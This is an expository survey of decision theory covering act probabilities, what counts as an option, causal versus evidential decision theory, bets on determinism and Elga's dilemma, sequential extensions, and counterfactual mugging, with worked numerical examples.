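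### Nothing left to choose

Levi also has an argument that doesn't rely on bets. He thinks principles of rational choice should divide the acts open to an agent into those she may rationally choose and those she may not. Suppose she finds A best and is certain that she will choose rationally. Then she is certain that she will do A and gives every other act probability zero. If acts she is certain not to do aren't open to her, A is the only open act, and the principles exclude nothing. Levi defends the thesis against Rabinowicz's doubts in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

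Hájek answers that a rational agent need not be certain of her own rationality. But Frederic Schick had shown that the argument works for any agent who knows which rule she will follow, whether or not the rule is rational.

Joyce instead denies that an act with probability zero is always closed to the agent. If she is certain she will stay because someone has locked the door, leaving is closed to her. If she is certain only because she has decided to stay, she can change her mind, and her new decision would be conclusive evidence that she will leave. For Joyce, an act is under her control if she is certain to do it on the causal supposition that she decides to. She can believe this even if she is certain she won't decide to. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce uses a similar idea against Jeffrey, arguing that an agent can create evidence about her own acts that outweighs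 earlier correlations between acts and states. Hájek similarly argues that someone who is certain to choose the red wine is still able to choose the white.

Herrmann objects that both replies violate austerity because they make the agent able to do what her own picture of the world excludes. The objection has little force for a causal decision theorist, who already had to put such excluded propositions back into the algebra to handle a perfect predictor.

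### What each answer does to the setting

If Spohn and Levi are right, the theorist has to remove from the algebra both the acts and propositions whose probabilities depend on those of the acts, such as the proposition that the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is full. Let x be the agent's probability of taking one box, and suppose the predictor is 99% accurate. The probability that the opaque box is full is then 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x). If x has no value, the formula gives no probability, and the conditional probabilities alone allow anything from 0.01 to 0.99. A follower of CDT can still take both boxes, because doing so is better by $1,000 whether or not the opaque box is full. In a problem where neither act dominates, she would need another way to assign probabilities to the states.

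EDT can also work without act probabilities if the theorist supplies the conditional probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 directly. But this is no longer the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which obtains these conditional probabilities by dividing by the probability of the act.

If Joyce and Hájek are right, the algebra can include the agent's acts, but some may have probability zero. Suppose a hiker can go left to a hut worth 10 to her or right to a shelter worth 5, and her prior probability of going left is zero. EDT's value for going left is then 0/0, which can't be compared with 5. If she therefore goes right, she confirms her prediction. Conditioning on new evidence can't fix this, because it can't raise a probability from zero.

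The probability she gives to taking an option doesn't affect the option's value, as long as it is positive. Suppose she gives 0.0009 to going left and finding the hut open, which is worth 10, and 0.0001 to going left and finding it closed, which is worth 0. Going left then has a value of 0.009/0.001 = 9, and she goes left. Once she has decided this, going right has a probability of zero, but this doesn't matter if she has already compared the two. The theorist therefore has to say which probabilities to use in the calculation. *Options for Decision Theory* (Mullen, 2018) specifies those the agent has before she chooses.

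One remedy is forced exploration, which makes the agent take every act with at least a small probability ε. This can greatly lower the agent's expected utility. Suppose there is a third path that leads over a cliff and is worth −1,000, and ε is 0.01. If the hiker goes left with probability 0.98 and takes each of the other paths with probability 0.01, her expected utility is 9.8 + 0.05 − 10 = −0.15, whereas always going right would give her 5.

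A smaller ε reduces that loss, but exploration, which was meant only to make EDT's values defined, can also give misleading values that change EDT's advice. Suppose Newcomb's predictor perfectly forecasts the agent's plan but not her random departures from it. If she plans to take one box, she takes both only when she explores, and the opaque box is then full. Conditional on taking both she gets $1,001,000, compared with $1,000,000 for one box, so EDT recommends taking both. If she plans to take both, the opaque box is always empty, and taking it alone gets her nothing. The only stable plan is therefore to take both boxes, however small ε is. If the predictor also forecasts the random departures, EDT recommends one box as before.

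A theorist could instead stipulate conditional probabilities for acts that have probability zero. This defines a value for going left, but the agent's other probabilities don't constrain that value. A hiker whose stipulated beliefs about the left path are too pessimistic will still never take it. For agents that are programs, a theorist could also use the chicken rule, which makes a program take any action it can prove it won't take.

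### What are the options?

So far we have taken the list of acts for granted. Schwarz's *Objects of Choice* (2020) asks which propositions should be on it. In his example, someone finds a berry on a bush. It is a blueberry, but for all she knows it could be a poisonous tutsan berry. Suppose she gives poison a probability of 0.2, and that a blueberry is worth 5 to her and a tutsan berry −50. "I eat a blueberry" has a value of 5, which leaves out the risk of poison, while "I eat a berry from this bush" has a value of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50 = −6.

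Schwarz concludes that an option must be something the agent can become rationally certain of just by making a decision. Even "I raise my arms" fails this test, because she might be paralysed. If we counted it as an option, we would rate it more highly for ruling out paralysis, but her wish not to be paralysed gives her no reason to raise her arms.

The options must also distinguish all the acts she could perform. Jeffrey described a marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle, and who in effect chooses among thousands of positions of his joints. The proposition "I shoot at the target" covers too many of these positions. A proposition that gave the exact angles would distinguish them, but the marksman could not become certain of it by deciding.

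Several philosophers have proposed that options are decisions or attempts, since outside events seem less likely to interfere with these. Schwarz replies that the marksman has no suitably detailed decision in mind, and that people can be unsure what they have decided. Jeffrey proposed that an option can assign probabilities to several acts. For example, a robot might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. If it learns that the floor is probably slippery, those probabilities might change to 0.5 each. Schwarz objects that Jeffrey doesn't explain how the robot works out these numbers.

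Schwarz's solution is to add "virtual" propositions to the agent's probability space, one for each internal state that can control its behaviour. The robot has a motor command L, and its probability space contains a tag, L*, for that command. Each command has its own tag, so the robot can distinguish them. Because L* describes nothing in the world and has no logical connection to any ordinary proposition, the robot can become certain of it without evidence. The robot gives moving left a probability of 0.8 conditional on L*, and revises that number as it sees what happens after it chooses L*.

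This gives up part of what made the Jeffrey–Bolker framework attractive, because the objects of choice are no longer ordinary propositions about nature. Schwarz accepts that, and suggests it might explain why people want to treat choices as interventions. His tags don't remove the problem of zero probabilities. An agent who is certain in advance that she won't choose L* still can't condition on L* by dividing by its probability, which is zero.

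Mullen defends the view that options are decisions, and in the usual case he counts as an option every decision that the agent is certain she can make. She might be wrong about what she can do, so he also changes the rule for choosing. Under his rule, she ought to do as much of the best option as she can, and if she can do none of it, there is nothing she ought to do. Schwarz keeps the requirement that an agent can realise each of her options, and sets aside cases in which something might stop her from deciding.

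Mullen addresses one of these cases, in which Brenda thinks a demon may strike her down just as she is about to decide to ford a creek. Suppose the probability that the demon strikes is 0.3, being struck down is worth −100, and fording is worth 10. If she decides to ford, the demon has not struck, so the decision has a value of 10 and the calculation ignores the danger. Mullen replaces this option with the conditional "if Brenda were able to decide to ford the creek, she would", which can be true even if the demon stops her. If conditioning on it leaves the probability of a strike at 0.3, its value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23. The calculation now includes the danger, but the option has become a fact about what Brenda would do, which is an odd thing to choose.

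### Control as tracking desirability

Mullen and Schwarz both start from what an agent can do or thinks she can do. Herrmann tries to identify an agent's options from her probabilities and utilities alone. He uses partitions, which are sets of propositions of which exactly one is true. On his account, an agent takes herself to control a partition if her probabilities for its members track their desirability, that is, if a member becomes more probable when she learns something that makes it the most desirable.

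His example is Hyperion, the titan in Keats's poem, who is deciding whether to fight Apollo. Hyperion wants to fight if Apollo is alone, but not if Artemis joins in. He can ask the prophet Phoebe, who is never wrong but may not answer. Suppose he thinks Artemis will join with probability 0.4 and that Phoebe will answer with probability 0.5, independently of what Artemis does. Fighting Apollo alone is worth 10, fighting both is worth −5, and staying away is worth 0. If Phoebe says nothing, fighting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so he fights unless he hears that Artemis is coming. The probability of hearing that is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. He therefore gives staying away a probability of 0.2 and fighting 0.8, only because he doesn't know what he will learn.

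For complete control, Herrmann requires that each act have some possible evidence that would make it more desirable than the others, and that whenever the agent learns such evidence, that act is certain. "Artemis will join" is such evidence for staying away. If Artemis will join, the probability that Hyperion stays away is only 0.5, because Phoebe may keep silent, but if Hyperion learns that Artemis will join, the probability is 1.

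Herrmann's evidence for fighting is a trivial truth, which represents learning nothing and marks fighting as the default. The obvious alternative, "Artemis will not join", doesn't work because Hyperion is certain that he will fight in that case, so staying away has no defined value to compare with fighting.

A weaker condition for partial control requires that learning E make the best act more probable than the truth of E alone does, without making it certain. Herrmann applies this condition to Vavova's example, given in reply to Hájek, of a runner who has evidence that she may give up on a marathon even if she decides to run it.

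This account answers Spohn by giving act probabilities a use in deliberation, where they help to identify which propositions are acts. But Herrmann agrees with Levi about the moment of choice. Once Hyperion hears that Artemis is coming, fighting has a probability of zero and there is nothing left to decide. Levi distinguished rational agents, who apply principles of choice to themselves, from rational automata, which can predict their own choices. Herrmann concedes that his account may describe only automata, and thinks this limitation may follow from treating an agent as part of nature.

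Liu and Price argue that the dispute between Joyce and Levi is essentially terminological, because the two use words such as "prediction" and "belief" differently. This explanation fits their apparent disagreement about what an agent believes while deliberating. It fits less well with the question of whether an act with probability zero can still be an option, because the answer affects what the algebra must contain. Herrmann says such an act is not an option, which doesn't change the hiker's case. She is certain that she won't go left, so going left is not an option for her, and she violates no requirement of the theory.

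Herrmann also leaves open whether tracking is enough for control, and there is reason to doubt it. Suppose the agent has a friend who shares her tastes, reads the same reviews and always picks the restaurant. Whenever the agent learns that one restaurant is better, she becomes certain that they will eat there. Her probabilities track desirability perfectly, but she doesn't control the choice. Herrmann mentions that one could replace the conditional probabilities in his definition with causal ones. This would exclude the restaurant case, because her reading the review doesn't cause her friend's choice, but the agent would then need causal beliefs before she could identify her options.

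## How much causal structure should be given?

A follower of CDT needs causal beliefs even when she knows her options, because her probabilities and utilities don't settle which act she should choose. Suppose that smoking is worth 10 to her and cancer −100, and that she thinks 50% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer. If smoking causes the difference, the expected utility is 10 − 50 = −40 for smoking and −20 for abstaining, so she should abstain. If instead a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless, abstaining doesn't protect her, so she should smoke. The probabilities and utilities are the same in both cases.

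Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, follows Joyce in calling the missing ingredient a causal probability. In CDT, P_A is this probability, and causal decision theorists give different accounts of where it comes from.

### Three ways to supply the causal facts

We can compare three of these accounts on the gene version of the smoking case. Suppose half of all people carry the gene. Carriers smoke with probability 0.8 and get cancer with probability 0.6, while non-carriers smoke with probability 0.2 and get cancer with probability 0.1. These numbers give the cancer rates above, 50% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers.

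Allan Gibbard and William Harper use counterfactuals. In the general formula for expected utility, they set

P_A(O) = P(A □→ O),

where "A □→ O" means "if the agent were to do A, O would result". On David Lewis's account, this is true if O holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which she does A. These worlds match the actual past until shortly before she acts, so her genes are the same in all of them. If her genes and the rest of her constitution already settle whether she will get cancer, the probability that she would get it if she smoked is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. It is also 0.35 if she abstained. Smoking is therefore worth 10 − 35 = −25 and abstaining −35. The formula has a gap, which Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, points out. If cancer is partly a matter of chance, it may be false that she would get cancer and also false that she wouldn't, so the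 formula has no outcome to weight.

Lewis's own version of CDT avoids this gap. It uses dependency hypotheses, each of which fully specifies how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. In the notation of Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, the theory sets

P_A(O) = Σ P(K) × P(O | A and K),

where K ranges over the dependency hypotheses. In the smoking case there are two. Either her chance of cancer is 0.6 whatever she does, or it is 0.1 whatever she does. Each has a probability of 0.5, which again gives 0.35. EDT differs only in weighting the hypotheses by their probability given the act. Since 80% of smokers carry the gene, it gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5 for smoking. An agent who isn't sure that smoking is harmless can add hypotheses on which it causes cancer.

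Other theorists use causal graphs. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains this approach with a similar smoking case. The graph has an arrow from the gene to smoking and another from the gene to cancer, but no arrow from smoking to cancer. Writing "do(smoke)" for an intervention that makes her smoke, we have

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = Σ P(g) × P(cancer | g and smoke),

where g ranges over having and lacking the gene. The intervention cuts the arrow into smoking, so the gene keeps its probability of 0.5 and the answer is 0.35 once more.

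The graph approach sometimes conflicts with Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, uses the example of a firing squad. A court orders an execution, a captain signals, and two executioners fire, with either shot enough to kill the prisoner. If the captain had not signalled, neither executioner would have fired and the prisoner would have lived. Intervening to make one executioner fire, as he did anyway, cuts his link to the captain. In the altered graph he still fires if there is no signal, and the prisoner dies. We therefore get "if he fired, then if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died". He did fire, but it is false that the prisoner would have died without the signal. This breaks modus ponens, which is valid in Lewis's theory. Stern credits the discovery to Rachel Briggs and proposes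 a new theory of counterfactuals to fit the graphs. A single choice rarely involves one counterfactual inside another, so the conflict doesn't affect most decision problems.

All three accounts represent what depends on an act, which can differ from what the act causes. In Kment's example, you and Mary each have a button. A government department will improve the world tomorrow if anyone presses either button today, and you are certain that Mary will press hers tonight. If you press yours first, you cause the improvement, but it would have happened anyway, so you have no reason to press unless you care who gets the credit. "Choose the act whose causal consequences are best" is therefore only a rough summary of CDT.

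### Can an agent do without the causal facts?

An evidentialist can object that these accounts all require too much from the theorist, who has to supply a ranking of worlds by similarity, a list of dependency hypotheses or a graph, while EDT needs only probabilities and utilities. According to Vassend, followers of EDT have also tended to find causation metaphysically suspect. They argue that when CDT gives the right advice, EDT gives it too, provided the agent takes all her evidence into account.

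Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" is an example. If the gene leads people to smoke by making them crave cigarettes, the agent can notice whether she has the craving. Suppose she does, which raises her probability of having the gene to 0.8. Whether she then smokes gives her no further evidence about the gene. Her probability of cancer is 0.5 either way, so EDT values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, and she smokes.

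Vassend describes this as conditioning on a confounder, a variable that explains the correlation between the act and the outcome. A causalist would say that the evidentialist needs the causal graph to know which variables are confounders. The tickle defence seems to avoid this objection, because the craving is part of the agent's evidence and she should condition on it whether or not it is a confounder. But the defence works only if she has a craving and can detect it.

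Vassend also has an argument that doesn't involve correlated acts and states. In some ordinary cases, the best act is clearly one that won't influence the outcome one cares about, and he argues that EDT can't represent this. Suppose a doctor thinks her patient will recover with probability 0.8 if left alone, and that either of two drugs would lower this to 0.5. She reasons that leaving the patient alone won't affect the recovery and that either drug would do harm.

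The obvious way to say "won't affect" in terms of evidence is that the probability of recovery given the act equals the unconditional probability of recovery. But the unconditional probability is an average over all the acts the doctor might perform. If she thinks the three acts equally likely, it is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.6, and leaving the patient alone raises it to 0.8. An average can equal its largest term only if all its terms are equal, so an act that leaves the probability of recovery unchanged can be best only if every other act leaves it unchanged too. A causal graph avoids this problem because it can include a variable for interventions, with a value for not intervening.

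EDT still gives the doctor the right advice, so the argument is about whether it captures her reasons. Vassend thinks a complete theory of rational action should capture them. He adds that people without precise probabilities often decide by making inferences like hers. He also argues that if evidentialists may justify their probabilities however they like, EDT is no different from CDT. An evidentialist could reply that influence is a comparison between acts, and that recovery is more probable given no treatment than given either drug. This reply seems to be enough for an agent who already has all the conditional probabilities, but the argument is stronger for an agent who has to work them out from what she knows about drugs and patients.

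Price proposes to end the dispute by changing the account of causation. On his view, a belief is causal because it constrains the conditional probabilities EDT uses. If a predictor is so uncanny that the agent rationally treats her choice as evidence about a box already filled, causation is strange in that case, and she should take one box. In more realistic cases, Price sides with the causalists. On this account, causal facts aren't an extra input, but we may have to accept that some choices affect the past.

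### A bet on the past

Determinism makes it much harder to say what depends on an act. If determinism is true, the state of the world at any one time and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens, including what people choose. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed describes Suzie, who is certain of determinism and is about to raise or lower her hand. She faces a bet concerning a proposition P about the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC. P is true if that state and the actual laws together determine that she now lowers her hand.

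| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$10 |

Let p be Suzie's probability for P. On Lewis's account, the closest worlds where she raises her hand have the same distant past as the closest worlds where she lowers it, so P is true in all of them or in none. Raising her hand is therefore worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and lowering it is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Raising it is worth $9 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends raising it.

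But Suzie also knows that P is true if and only if she lowers her hand. She is certain to lose $1 if she raises it and to win $1 if she lowers it, so EDT recommends lowering it.

If the CDT calculation is wrong, it is because it gives weight to the $10 win and the $10 loss, although Suzie is certain that neither will happen. Lewis's closest worlds keep the past as it was, so for an agent to act differently in them, a small violation of the laws, which Lewis calls a "miracle", has to occur just before she acts. Ahmed argues that raising Suzie's hand therefore amounts to a bet at ten to one that the laws of nature will fail within five minutes.

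The natural repair is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, sets out the same choice, since under determinism, if anything in the present were different, either the laws would be broken or the distant past would have been different. An agent who holds the laws fixed will lower her hand, because P would be false if she raised it. However, Kment describes another bet that this agent loses. The payoffs are the same, but the proposition is now that the laws, combined with the universe's actual state at noon yesterday, necessitate a lowered hand. Because the proposition refers to yesterday's actual state, its truth can vary only with the laws, so the agent will treat it as independent of her choice, raise her hand and lose $1.

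Some causalists answer that the table is misleading because two of its four outcomes can't occur. Ahmed replies that CDT itself requires them. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a causalist also has to count the $1,001,000 outcome, which can't occur either. Others point out that many causalists already take both boxes in that problem and accept that they will end up with less. Ahmed reports that everyone he has asked would lower their hand, including the causalists, who denied that CDT recommends anything else. He also thinks that a problem about an infallible predictor is easy to dismiss, while many sensible people believe in determinism.

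Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, shares Ahmed's judgement about bets on the laws but not about bets on the past. He thinks Ahmed's informal wording, that the past "causes you to lower your hand", misleads readers. That claim implies that you will lower your hand, so whether the claim is true may not be outside your control. Ahmed's exact version of P doesn't mention causes, but readers may still have the informal version in mind when they judge the case.

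Giving up determinism doesn't remove the problem. Ahmed imagines chancy laws and a proposition Q about the distant past. Suppose Q is 20% likely given that Suzie raises her hand and 80% likely given that she lowers it. Raising pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. Lowering pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. CDT recommends raising, since it leaves her $2 better off whether or not Q is true. But her expected payoff is −$0.20 given that she raises her hand (0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1) and $0.20 given that she lowers it (0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3).

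A view of causation like Price's avoids the sure loss. If causes are whatever an agent can use to control things, Suzie's raising her hand counts as a cause of the state of the world in 10 million BC, and CDT agrees with EDT. Ahmed objects that every human action would then affect all the past events that determined it, and he doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation. He invites anyone who accepts such a theory to conclude that, if CDT is true, everything we do influences the distant past.

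### Elga's dilemma

Ahmed argues against versions of CDT one at a time. Elga, a causal decision theorist, shows that no theory of the form Σ P_A(o) × U(o) can give the advice he wants in both of two problems, however it defines P_A.

In Betting on the Laws, the agent thinks a deterministic theory D is more likely than not true. She endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. She gets 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. It seems obvious that she should endorse D.

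In Newcomb on the Past, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises her hand now. She gets M if H is true, and a further T if she keeps her hand down. Her choice can't affect the world in 1900, and keeping her hand down is worth T more whether or not H is true. For a causalist, keeping her hand down is the same as taking both boxes.

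Write P_up and P_down for the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand and on the supposition that she keeps it down. If her hand is up and D is true, H must be true as well, so P_up(H) is at least P_up(D). If her hand is down and H is true, D must be false, so P_down(not D) is at least P_down(H). Finally, if she is to keep her hand down in Newcomb on the Past however large M is compared with T, P_down(H) must be at least P_up(H). Together these give

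P_down(not D) ≥ P_down(H) ≥ P_up(H) ≥ P_up(D).

But she should endorse D in Betting on the Laws only if P_up(D) is greater than P_down(not D), which contradicts this.

For example, suppose D has a probability of 0.9, M is 1,000,000 and T is 1,000. If the agent holds the laws fixed, D keeps its probability of 0.9 under both suppositions, so H has a probability of at least 0.9 if she raises her hand and at most 0.1 if she doesn't. In Newcomb on the Past, raising it is then worth at least 900,000 and keeping it down is worth at most 101,000, so she gives up the causalist's choice. If she instead holds the past fixed and gives H a probability of 0.5, then in Betting on the Laws endorsing D is worth at most 0.5 and denying it is worth at least 0.5, so she has no reason to endorse a theory she is 90% sure of.

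The result also applies to EDT, but evidentialists are willing to raise their hands in Newcomb on the Past, whereas causalists have to give up something they want to keep.

### Changing the counterfactuals

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow defends CDT in a related debate by attributing the problem to theories of subjunctive supposition, which say what would happen if the agent acted. Suppose an agent may bet on a fair coin, gaining $100 on heads and losing $50 on tails, and an oracle who can see the future has told her that it will land tails. If we set the probability that she would win equal to the coin's chance of landing heads, the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, and CDT recommends a bet she knows she will lose. Gallow keeps CDT's decision rule but requires that any fact causally independent of her choice stay the same under the supposition. The coin would then still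 land tails if she bet, so the bet is worth −$50.

This remedy is harder to apply to Elga's problems. Suppose that D is true, H is false and the agent keeps her hand down. The laws and the past are causally independent of her choice, so she must hold both fixed when she supposes that she raises it. But there is no possible world in which D is true, H is false and her hand is up. As Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism*, an agent can have no control over certain facts and still have control over something that follows from them. The laws and the past are outside her control, but under determinism they jointly entail what she does.

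In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren suggest either adding impossible worlds to the theory of counterfactuals or describing the problem with rigid designators (expressions that pick out the same thing in every world). With impossible worlds, an agent can hold both the laws and the past fixed. She endorses D, keeps her hand down in Newcomb on the Past and, since P is about the past, raises her hand in Suzie's bet. Someone who shares Schwarz's intuitions may be content with that. The drawback is that the setting now has to give probabilities to contradictions. It might also have to do so when we ask what would happen if a known program gave a different output.

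Elga also considers letting the supposition vary with the problem, so that the agent holds the laws fixed when betting on the laws and the past fixed when betting on the past. It is then hard to say what she should do in a problem that combines the two bets.

### Changing the rule or the credences

Kment keeps ordinary possible worlds but changes how the agent evaluates her options. Under his rule, she holds fixed everything her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluates each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. In Suzie's bet, raising her hand is compatible with the past and the laws only if P is false, and lowering it only if P is true, so raising it is worth −$1 and lowering it is worth $1.

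Kment's theory mixes EDT and CDT. An agent should follow EDT if she assumes that facts unaffected by her act determine it, follow CDT if she assumes that they don't, and take a weighted average of the two if she is unsure. In Newcomb's problem, she should therefore take one box if she is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice, and both boxes if she is certain that they don't. It is odd that the advice depends on a question in physics when the boxes and the predictor's record are the same. Kment accepts that his theory requires restricting dominance reasoning, and argues that there are independent reasons to do so.

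Kment's rule also changes what counts as a proposition. Under determinism, "the laws and yesterday's state" and "the laws and tomorrow's state" are true in exactly the same worlds. He needs the agent's decision to affect the second but not the first, so he can't treat propositions as sets of worlds, as Jeffrey's framework usually does.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, make a smaller change to Lewis's theory. According to Elga, they exclude from the calculation any combination of act and dependency hypothesis that the laws rule out. This removes the $10 win and the $10 loss from Suzie's table, so she lowers her hand. Sandgren and Williamson hope their theory always recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it does.

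Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, keeps CDT's rule and examines the credences it uses. CDT's advice can depend on what the agent expects to do. In Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, Death waits in whichever city, Aleppo or Damascus, he has predicted the agent will visit. If his predictions are perfect and survival is worth 1, the value of going to Aleppo equals the probability she assigns to going to Damascus, and vice versa, so CDT favours whichever city she thinks she is less likely to visit.

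Fusco treats the laws of nature as a predictor of this kind. As the agent becomes more confident that she will raise her hand, she also becomes more confident that the laws and the past were going to make her raise it. Elga's proof assumes that the agent has the same prior in both problems, and Fusco rejects this assumption because the agent's credences shift as she deliberates.

But new credences alone aren't enough. As long as the agent holds the past fixed and gives impossible combinations a probability of zero, P_up(D) can't exceed P(H), and P(H) can't exceed P_down(not D). Denying D is then at least as good as endorsing it, whatever prior she has reached. A solution must therefore also relax one of these two conditions, and Fusco identifies the zero probabilities as an assumption of Elga's. Shifting credences don't help Suzie either, because raising her hand is better by $9 at every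 value of p. The approach also requires the agent to assign probabilities to her own acts while she deliberates, so Levi and Spohn would reject it.

A causalist can instead deny that the troublesome cases are decisions of the relevant kind. Elga attributes a version of this reply to Joyce, who denies that a bet on the past is a genuine Newcomb problem, since no list of states represents it properly. Ahmed considers a broader version, on which CDT doesn't apply to Suzie because her choice isn't free. On that view, any evidence for determinism would be evidence that CDT doesn't apply to people. Ahmed answers that a decision theory should cover the choices people actually face, whether or not the past determined them.

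## Is the thing chosen an act, a policy or a program?

Suzie, deciding whether to raise her hand, and the smoker, deciding whether to smoke, each choose a single act at a single time. A theorist can instead let an agent choose a policy, which fixes an act for every observation it might make, or choose the program it runs. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of intelligent agents, calls the theory of choosing acts action theory, that of choosing policies policy theory, and that of choosing programs agent theory.

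Action theory, policy theory and agent theory differ in what the environment may depend on. In action theory, the environment responds only to what the agent does. In policy theory, it can also respond to what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so a predictor can simulate the agent and reward it based on the result. In agent theory, it can respond to anything about the physical agent, including how much memory its program uses and how hot its processor gets. Two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs have the same policy, so policy theory can't rank one above the other, but in agent theory the one that finishes sooner can be better.

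Wyeth sees action theory as a simplification of policy theory, and policy theory as a simplification of agent theory. Action theory has been by far the most useful in practice. He asks why an environment should be able to depend on an agent's policy but not its program, a question policy theorists should answer. He counts CDT as an action theory, but EDT is harder to place because it has a version of each kind.

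### Sequences of choices

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) found these versions by extending EDT to an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e with utility u(e). The history h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. The environment has a hidden state that can influence the agent's actions and percepts. The agent has a probability distribution μ over hidden states, actions and percepts, and it gives every action a positive probability to avoid the problem of zero probabilities.

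The value of taking a and then following a policy π is

V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | …) × (u(e) + V(h, a, e)),

where the sum runs over the possible percepts and V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with π after e. The theories differ in what replaces the dots.

| Theory | What replaces the dots | What the agent counts as evidence about the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential (SAEDT) | h and a | The history and the next action |
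| Policy-evidential (SPEDT) | h, a and the rest of π | The history, the next action and the plan for later |
| Causal (SCDT) | h and do(a) | The history only |

Each theory recommends a policy that is best from every history onwards, given that the agent will keep following it. This excludes plans that the agent would later abandon.

A policy version of CDT would intervene on all the agent's future actions instead of only the next one. Everitt and colleagues prove that this makes no difference, so CDT has only one extension. An action the agent intervenes on carries no information about the hidden state, and later actions can't cause an earlier percept.

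The theories give the following advice in five problems.

| Problem | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent about looking, both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet |

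The contract costs $300,000 and makes the agent pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A follower of SCDT signs if it can do so before the prediction, because signing causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, and it ends up with $700,000. The evidential agents expect to take one box anyway, so they don't pay for the contract.

In the looking problem, the agent may open the opaque box before choosing. Evidential agents would take both boxes once they knew what was inside. According to *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, looking and then taking both boxes is worth $501,000 under SAEDT, because looking is no evidence about the contents. It is worth only $11,000 under SPEDT, because a plan to take both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Taking one box without looking is worth $990,000 under either theory, so both kinds of agent avoid free information. Looking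 and then taking one box is also worth $990,000 under SPEDT, but the agent would abandon that plan once it saw the million.

The toxoplasmosis problem has the same structure as the smoking case, with a parasite in place of the gene and petting a kitten in place of smoking. Half of all agents have the parasite, which lowers their payoff by 10, and petting raises it by 1. In the version with a doctor, the agent can first give up 4 for a cure. An agent that declines the cure always meets a kitten if it is healthy, and meets one with probability 0.2 if it is infected. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with 0.2.

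SAEDT values skipping the doctor at −4.29, which is worse than the −4 for getting the cure, so the agent goes to the doctor. SPEDT also conditions on the plan not to pet, which lowers the probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.35. This raises the value of skipping the doctor to −3.55, so the agent doesn't go.

This disagreement depends on an odd detail of the model. An infected agent that meets no kitten still takes a second action, which has no effect, and the model gives the planned action a probability of 0.5. Conditioning on the policy therefore halves the weight of histories in which an infected agent meets no kitten. If the planned action had a probability close to 1, the probability of infection would come out at about 0.51, and a follower of SPEDT would see the doctor too. SPEDT conditions on the agent's actions matching the policy, which is weaker evidence than the agent having that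 policy.

Everitt and colleagues think the best theory is the one that gets the most utility. By that standard, SCDT does worse in the Newcomb problems and the evidential theories do worse in the toxoplasmosis problems. SCDT's recommendations also depend on which uncertainty the theorist puts into the hidden state. If the theorist treats all uncertainty as chance, the agent's action can't be evidence about a hidden state, and SCDT gives the same recommendations as SAEDT. The evidential theories' recommendations don't change. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state and which to treat as chance.

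### Paying after the coin has landed

An agent can condition on its whole policy and still differ from one that follows UDT. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a case that separates them. An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. (Nesov's version swaps heads and tails.)

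| | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Policy of refusing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy by an expected $4,950, but once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing and UDT recommends paying, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, a reference page from an online forum where people developed UDT. A follower of SPEDT also refuses, because its policy has to be best from every history onwards, including the one in which the coin has landed heads.

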